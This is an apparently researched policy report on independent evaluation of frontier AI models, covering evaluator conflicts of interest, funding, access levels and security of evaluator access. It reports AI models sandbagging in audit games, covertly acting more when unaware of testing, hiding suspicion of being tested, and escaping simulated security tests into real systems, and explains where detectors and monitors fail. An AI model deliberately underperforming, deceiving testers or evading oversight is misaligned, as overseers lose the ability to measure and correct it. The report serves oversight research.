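A developer that selects its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, or drop one after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Developers can also control which individuals take part. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a developer could use the same power to keep out a difficult critic. Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests for access OpenAI declines. A similar record of rejected staff would make abuse easier to spot.

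Payment matters most when it depends on the result, or when one client provides much of the evaluator's income. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. They also draw a lesson from Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. An honest audit could therefore have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee. Customers should likewise ask about all the business between an AI evaluator and the developer, since the evaluation contract may be the smallest part.

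Equity is harder to deal with than fees. Former employees of AI companies often hold shares they can't yet sell, so someone who left a developer last year may still gain if the company does well. The simplest remedy is to keep that person off any assessment of the developer or its close competitors.

Staff also move from evaluators to developers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, and developers can pay far more than a nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Long ones would be a heavy burden in such a small field. A short gap, combined with a ban on discussing jobs during an assessment, would remove the worst conflicts with less of a burden.

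An evaluator also needs the right to publish. Without it, an evaluator can help the developer's engineers but not the public.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has tried to write these concerns into a standard called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The most detailed criticism of the standard is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which goes through its conflict-of-interest provisions and finds a gap in each.

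| Subject | The gap, according to Bak-Coleman | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | Someone could assess a former employer, or a future one |
| Ownership | Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but nothing expressly bars a competitor from controlling them | A rival could influence the findings |
| Personal ties | The rules are soft on family, friends and colleagues | An evaluator could pass shares to a relative |
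| Future access | The standard has no answer to a developer's power over later invitations | Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be gentle |
| Donors | Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies | A donor could lose money if the evaluator reports a serious problem |

Bak-Coleman uses a hypothetical case to show how the gaps combine. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. Meanwhile, the father considers investing in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, with new equity to replace what he gave up.

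The gaps in AEF-1 show that a compromised evaluator could meet the standard, but they are not evidence that any evaluator has slanted a report. AEF-1 also describes its conditions as a minimum. Bak-Coleman therefore goes too far in concluding that AEF-1 makes evaluations captured by the industry look independent. Most of the gaps would be easy to close, for example by asking evaluators about their past two years of employment and any job offers. Future access is the exception, because the developer controls it whatever the evaluator discloses. Closing that gap would take a contract covering several years, or a public body with the power to send evaluators in.

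On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, that goes further on commercial ties. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It calls on all frontier developers to embed "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Under its conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or pay or reward them according to what they find.

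The letter also asks each developer to admit several evaluators with different expertise, who should be free to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would limit the damage if one evaluator proved too friendly to the company. Evaluators, for their part, should disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under.

These conditions allow a developer to pay for an evaluation, provided the fee doesn't depend on the outcome. They seem to rule out Scale as an evaluator of frontier models, since Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, and any large consultancy would find them hard to meet. That benefits the specialist groups behind the Forum, which compete with consultancies for this work. The conditions are still good ones, because they would have covered the conflict of interest at Arthur Andersen.

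### METR and its donors

METR has the cleanest financial arrangement of the well-known private evaluators. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It agreed to assess Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could edit the summary but METR had the final say over it.

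Donations fund METR's work, and it raised about $71 million in 2026, so it can turn down a developer that offers poor terms without laying off staff. But it would still lose the access that its reputation depends on.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that developers have also given METR access and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free use of a model is unavoidable and harmless when METR is testing that model, but for other work it is closer to a gift, and it would be better for METR to state what it is worth or pay for it out of donations.

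David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The rule METR describes covers companies and executives but not investors or ordinary employees, so it does not fully answer these critics. The ties are a reason to want full disclosure of large donors and their holdings, but a weaker reason to dismiss METR's findings, which readers can judge from its published reports.

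Anthropic seems to value METR for being willing to examine uncomfortable questions. After METR studied how fast the company's research was accelerating, co-founder Sam McCandlish called the work "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea". In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access and let them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

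### Accenture and Anthropic

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has much closer commercial ties to it. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. By September 2026, Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

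The evaluation deal came on the same day as the open letter and fails the letter's test on commercial business by a wide margin. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, and a report that Claude is unsafe would hurt those sales. The person in charge, Marc Warner, also has this conflict because he runs Faculty and is Accenture's chief technology officer.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's announcement describes the same money more loosely, as investment in AI safety. The sum has caused some confusion, but neither document calls it a $1 billion fee. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's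 revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, so its wider business built on Claude is a larger concern for its independence.

Anthropic chose Accenture mainly for its knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI in practice. Accenture adds that Faculty has tested models for several leading developers and helped build the early warning system that Britain's health service used during the COVID-19 pandemic. These are sensible qualifications for testing safeguards in commercial products. They are weaker evidence that Faculty can detect a model that is trying to deceive its testers, although the deal includes alignment assessments, which look for that kind of behaviour.

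Anthropic concedes that the funding is not ideal, but says it is paying directly because the work is important and urgent. It says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. The deal isn't exclusive. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Accenture may work for other developers, and Anthropic planned to add more evaluators within weeks. METR's presence also helps, especially if METR and Accenture examine some of the same questions. If Accenture were the only outsider to assess a given risk, a favourable report would deserve little weight.

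### Goodfire and OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of each role, and the roles match the groups' specialties. Apollo looks for models that secretly work against their developers, METR looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Transluce reviews the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI says these first assessments should complement its safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough.

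Goodfire, by contrast, will use its own software to study the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. That seems right, and such work may improve safety more than another report would. But debugging a client's training run gives Goodfire a stake in the result, so it would be a poor choice to judge later whether the training had gone well.

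According to thezvi, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. If the report is accurate, the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. But a new offer could be worth far more to Goodfire's shareholders than any evaluation contract, and a scathing public evaluation might deter OpenAI from making one. An evaluator in this position should disclose any talks about a sale, and OpenAI should rule out making an offer during the assessment.

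### Who should pay

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that evaluators need a viable business model. Each way of paying them has a serious weakness.

Developer fees are the quickest funding to arrange, and they can grow with the industry. But they make the evaluator depend on money from the company it is judging, the same conflict of interest that ruined Arthur Andersen. A developer can reduce this conflict by agreeing to the whole fee in advance, committing to several years and giving up the right to cancel after a bad report. Even then, the evaluator will want the contract renewed as it nears its end.

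Philanthropy avoids direct payment by the developer, but much of the money available for AI safety comes from people who grew rich from AI. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, has taken donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees them as insiders who want more accountability. He may well be right, but such employees often own shares in their companies. Donations are also limited, and donors can lose interest at any time. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14.

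Under a levy, every developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue. An independent board would choose and pay the evaluators, so no company could reward or punish its own evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie describe a related early arrangement. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. A modern precedent is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which gets most of its money from charges on the banks it supervises.

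A voluntary levy would be fragile because there are so few frontier developers that the budget could shrink a lot if one left. A compulsory levy would need a law, and the companies would lobby over the rate and who sits on the board.

Public funding frees evaluators from relying on the companies for money, but it exposes them to political pressure. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome a damaging report, and it can cut the budget of an institute that produces one. Public salaries also make it hard for institutes to compete with developers for staff. In the United States, large new sums for public evaluators look unlikely soon, because President Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

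A compulsory levy, paid out by a board that the developers don't control, looks like the best of these options for routine assessments. Government institutes would still need their own budgets for work that depends on secret information. Until a levy exists, developers could at least use only evaluators who take no money from them for the most contested questions, such as whether a model is deceiving its testers. They could pay firms for work that others can check, such as finding a jailbreak that the developer's engineers can reproduce.

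## How much access an evaluator needs

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still reach the wrong answer if the developer shows it too little. Most of the names for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied them to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, which means access to material related to the model rather than to the model itself.

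Activations are the values a model computes while it processes an input, and gradients measure how its output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. This second classification is more useful because a developer can offer such fine-tuning without revealing the weights.

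| Access | What the evaluator receives | What it can test | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to any input, and sometimes the model's written reasoning, saved versions from earlier in training (checkpoints) or versions without safeguards | Scores on test questions; jailbreaks found by hand or by trial and error | The model has no dangerous ability that the prompts failed to bring out |
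| Grey-box | Also output probabilities, some activations, or fine-tuning | How likely a rare answer is; what the model can do after a little more training | Extra training has brought out everything the model can do |
| White-box | Also all weights, activations and gradients | Automated attacks; what the model represents internally | The developer trained the model in the way it describes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal test results, staff | What the model learned from; whether the developer's own tests were sound | The records are complete |

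These differences matter a great deal when an evaluator suspects a model of sandbagging, which means hiding a dangerous ability. If nobody notices, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on at least one test. The other three were harmless, though some behaved oddly in ways that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify the models trained to underperform, first without retraining any of them and then with permission to do so.

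### Black-box access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should accept, because it gives concrete evidence about the system being examined. A dangerous answer from the model is a finding regardless of what else the evaluator knows, but a test that turns up no dangerous answers is harder to interpret.

Suppose a chatbot won't explain how to grow a pathogen. It may lack the knowledge, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. A developer can help an evaluator tell these apart without giving access to the model's internals. The developer can switch off the filters, supply a "helpful-only" version that never had refusal training, and show the raw chain of thought instead of an edited summary. The raw reasoning may show whether the model tried and failed or chose not to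 try.

Tests of the helpful-only version estimate what a user could do after getting past every safeguard, while tests of the released version show how hard that would be. An evaluator needs access to both versions, and its report should state which one produced each result. Casper and colleagues write that a developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

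In the first phase of the contest, the second team spent 160 person-hours, mostly reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, including one that was in effect a copy of the model it used as its standard of honest behaviour. It also reported that it was confident only one of the five was fit to deploy, and that model was one of the two sandbaggers. Prompts often raised the harmless models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', so a higher score was weak evidence of sandbagging.

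The test was deliberately hard because the first team had trained its models to fool evaluators. In an easier trial round, the second team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, grew moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless model. A model that reasons in writing about whether to underperform might also be easier to catch. But an evaluator can't know in advance how hard a model will be to catch.

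### What a clean record proves

A clean test record provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose an evaluator runs a model *n* times and sees no failure. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

With 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A product that fails at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean runs. That may be possible for short questions, but an agent can take hours to finish a single task. Developers also restrict the number of queries. In their answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google and xAI said that evaluators had higher query limits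 than customers but were still restricted.

Even this calculation overstates what the evaluator can learn from testing, because it assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Attackers choose their inputs carefully, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. If an ability appears only after a particular trigger, three million runs without that trigger will miss it just as 3,000 would.

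### Output probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and grey-box access lets an evaluator see those probabilities. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a certain forbidden answer, the evaluator can calculate that directly instead of sampling until the answer appears. Charnock and colleagues note that this gives more accurate estimates than sampling. The method works best for short answers, because a long task has too many possible paths to add up.

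Fine-tuning is more useful for finding a hidden ability. If a model already has the ability, a little training on correct answers may be enough to make the model use it, whereas a model that lacks the ability should improve less.

In the second phase of the contest, the second team had 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised one sandbagger's scores on several tests, and the team identified that model as a sandbagger. The team also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but it wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, which it had suspected before. That model was underperforming on only one task, a set of hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time to train it on that task. The researchers later found that this training would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. The team finished with two correct out of five.

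Fine-tuning was better at removing the concealment than at proving it had occurred. One harmless model improved by 10 points after the same treatment, which made it look as if it had been concealing ability. This may not matter much for a decision about safeguards, because the developer can treat the higher score as the model's real ability and plan for it.

The method requires correct answers to train on, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks, and training on other tasks did not help expose the second sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues also warn that an ability might be harder to bring out if the model learned to hide it in some other way.

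### Activations and gradients

A model's activations can contain evidence that doesn't appear in its reply. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this evidence helps by training small detectors to distinguish lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models. They varied how much of each model a detector could see and how many examples it learned from. They scored each detector on how well it separated lies from honest replies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

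Without activations, detectors trained on 3,000 examples scored 0.90 on average. With activations from one layer, they scored 0.92 when trained on 100 examples and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Each further layer usually added 0.01 or less. A developer could therefore give evaluators activations from a single layer and keep the rest private with little loss in detector performance, at least for this kind of test.

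The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lies, extra access made the detector less accurate, perhaps because it had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. A detector's failure to find deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none, unless the evaluator has good reason to think that any lies would resemble those in the training data.

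How much access an evaluator needs also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries helped more than activations when estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Activations helped more when detecting a developer that secretly returned the model's answer to a different input. In that test, a detector that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Both experiments used tiny models built for the purpose, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

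Detectors based on activations also gave mixed results in the sandbagging contest. They correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but harmless habits in other models also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the results enough to act on them. The detectors failed on the other sandbagger.

With gradients, attack software can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to break a safeguard. An evaluator with white-box access can also alter the activations or weights directly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some of these attacks correlates with the success of held-out ordinary jailbreaks. Tampering can therefore give some warning of jailbreaks that the evaluator has not tried. Withstanding these attacks is better evidence of a model's safety than another few thousand random tests without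 a failure, because the attacks search for failures that random testing would probably miss.

### Training records and internal tests

Even full access to a model's weights doesn't show how the developer produced them, but training records can help. If the training data contained a lot of advanced virology and the model answers virology questions at a beginner's level, the evaluator has a reason to suspect sandbagging. If the developer carefully removed that material, the low score is more believable. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. An evaluator with a record of that training would know where to look.

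Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier contest in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. The result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data led to the discovery, because the successful team had both.

Developers sometimes offer a brief assurance instead of records. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but an evaluator who sees the full results can check the quality of the internal tests.

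*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems. Such evaluations can't establish whether the company's internal safeguards work in practice. This limitation matters in Illinois, where SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor would need documents and interviews at least as much as access to a model.

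### The Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues

Charnock and colleagues tried to spell out what the EU's Code of Practice means by "appropriate" access. They describe it along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide the information into training data, the set-up of the released product, internal tests, and safeguards.

The three dimensions are worth separating because a developer may provide a lot of one and little of another. More of one can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, when a test is short, output probabilities let an evaluator reach a firm result with fewer runs. But the authors don't think the dimensions are interchangeable in general. A complete description of the training data would not make a hidden trigger easy to find through black-box queries.

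They then combine the dimensions into three Access Levels and match each one to a standard named in the Code.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and optional filters | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds all activations and gradients, custom training methods and direct access to filters |
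| Information | Standing instructions to the model, its tools, broad topics in its training data, statements about internal tests, and how safeguards work | Adds product settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the filters' thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
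| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | Small updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Very large gains, or releases that depend on the result |

This mapping is the authors' interpretation, and they caution that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code. They also say that AL2 gives evaluators a longer period than AL1, but the minimum period is the same for both.

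An evaluator needs more than AL1 access to test a model that may be hiding an ability, because fine-tuning only becomes available at AL2. AL1 was the deepest model access that developers reported to the Future of Life Institute for their 2025 models. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, for example, had offered helpful-only or similar versions. Charnock and colleagues say AL2 is "clearly within reach". They are probably right, since OpenAI had given outsiders fine-tuning and output probabilities by 2023.

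### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are easy to confuse with Access Levels (ALs). An AL describes what a developer provides for the evaluation of one model, while an AAL describes how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusions about a company. For example, five weeks of white-box access could satisfy AL3, but AAL-3 requires an engagement of several years.

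| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access with some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
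| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
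| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access to the organisation, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

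AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors would use a model's internals to look for sandbagging. They would also check that the model they tested is the one the company deployed. A favourable AAL-1 report on a flagship product may be correct but not cover a more dangerous model that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues consider such omissions likely because developers run many versions at once, with different tools and safeguards.

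### Apollo's argument and the developers' objections

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that black-box tests are becoming less useful for detecting deception, mainly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove speculation about being tested, and its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run that experiment.

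Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough either. When Anthropic studied the internals of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model suspected it was being tested at a rate of 6.5%, but the model stated this suspicion at a rate of 0.8%.

Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to raw chains of thought, intermediate activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Under the broadest proposal, outside evaluators would get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer could show that this was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well.

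Goyal and colleagues attribute the companies' resistance mainly to trade secrets and privacy. Charnock and colleagues add the risk of leaks, the staff time needed to supervise evaluators and the possibility of delaying a release. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. It may be true for some questions, such as whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but the experiments on lies and sandbagging suggest that it is wrong for deception.

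Secrecy is a fairly weak reason to refuse everything on Apollo's list, because a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run tests there. Staff time is a better objection, especially just before a model release. Even so, parity with the developer's own staff is a reasonable default. If the staff needed a tool to trust a result, an outsider who must judge that result probably needs it too.

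Apollo, which earns part of its income from such evaluations, overstates what evaluators can learn from activations. Activations did not reliably expose the sandbagging models, and lie detectors often failed on unfamiliar lies. Fine-tuning has the better record so far and reveals less about the model, so an evaluator who can get only one kind of access should probably ask for fine-tuning.

### Time as a form of access

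Deeper access helps little if evaluators don't have time to use it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the periods that developers and evaluators have published. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so anyone relying on a particular figure should check the original report.

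| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
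| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 may agree, since 15 working days is three weeks. Charnock and colleagues also report less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's survey answer of two to three weeks fits the figure for GPT-5. Many developers publish no durations, so the ones listed may not be typical.

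None of these periods reached 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest. METR received a version four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. Of the developers that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, only xAI clearly exceeded the Code's figure.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks of access or less can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests, build special tools or repeat tests that went wrong. But a longer period may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Evaluators can reduce the risk of outdated results by building their tests on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important ones on the final version.

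An evaluator may decline to give a formal assessment when time is short, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. According to miclchen, Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop.

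## Protecting secrets and outside systems during an evaluation

An evaluator with more access can find more problems, but that access also raises the risk that the developer's secrets leak or that the test harms someone who has no part in it. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that should have stayed inside a simulation.

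### Leaks and the Access–Risk Matrix

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model it was still developing, to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on consultations with 39 experts from developers, evaluation groups, government and civil society, held individually and in three online workshops between October and December 2025.

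The paper's main product is the Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of attack or accident. "High" means the access is a primary route and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps significantly, and "Low" means it helps only indirectly. A dash means the authors gave no rating.

| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
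|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
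| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative, and they don't estimate how often anything goes wrong. Some need careful interpretation. Queries are rated "High" for jailbreaks, but finding jailbreaks is often the evaluator's job. The row on tools has a dash for credential compromise, which looks like an oversight because that row covers login tokens and another table in the paper lists the risk.

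Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. This includes fine-tuning, which is also one of the best ways to expose a hidden ability. The rating makes sense for an intruder who can alter the version that customers use. But an evaluator only needs to fine-tune a separate copy, which the developer can delete afterwards, so the rating is a weak reason to refuse fine-tuning.

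The paper then pairs the risks with safeguards. Developers are responsible for the technical safeguards and share responsibility with evaluators for most of the procedural and contractual ones.

| Risk | What happens | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone takes the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Systems that block file exports; session logs; a duty to destroy data |
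| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Access only to what the agreed task requires; a ban on collecting outputs to train an imitation |
| Model manipulation | Someone permanently changes how the model behaves | No entry |
| Jailbreak | Someone gets past the model's safeguards | Fine-tuning in isolation; time limits; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
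| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Vetting of evaluators; rapid reports of dangerous abilities to the developer |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | Data-loss prevention tools; security training; a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Hardware security keys; alerts for unusual activity; a security check before access begins |
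| Access persistence | An account still works after the evaluation ends | Automatic expiry; a checklist for closing accounts |

The missing entry for model manipulation matters, although isolated fine-tuning would deal with much of the problem. Most of these safeguards are ordinary computer security, and an evaluator can accept them without losing much. There is also little evidence that evaluators cause leaks. Apart from LLaMA, most of the paper's examples involve criminals, competitors or careless contractors.

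### Rooms, laptops and remote access

A developer can keep confidential material on its premises by having evaluators work there. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The article also reports that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

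On-site work suits source code and internal documents, which are easy to copy and hard to protect once they leave the site. However, the evaluator can send only a few people, and they can't easily consult colleagues elsewhere. An escort who accompanies them also learns which questions they ask, and employees may be less frank with the escort present.

Evaluators can avoid travelling to the developer's site if the developer lends them a laptop they can take away, but the developer can usually see what is on a laptop it manages. Evaluators who draft their report on that laptop may be showing the developer their conclusions before they have finished. They should keep the developer's files on its laptop and write their analysis on their own computers, with a rule about what they may transfer between the two.

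In a remote secure environment, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator runs tests from its own office. This is probably the best choice for most work on a model, because the evaluator can use its whole team. However, the evaluator's own software may not run there without the developer's help, and the developer can log every query. These logs help to catch theft, and Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review patterns of queries. But the developer could also see the tests in the logs and train a model to pass them. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would need the evaluator's consent to keep such logs. One compromise is to seal the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

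The developer can also run the tests itself and send the results to the evaluator. This exposes the fewest secrets but gives the evaluator the least independence. The evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the right model and returned every result, and it can't easily follow up on a strange answer. As a check, the evaluator can include some questions it has already put to the same model directly and compare the answers. This method is acceptable for a narrow measurement that involves very sensitive data, but it is a poor basis for a general judgement about safety.

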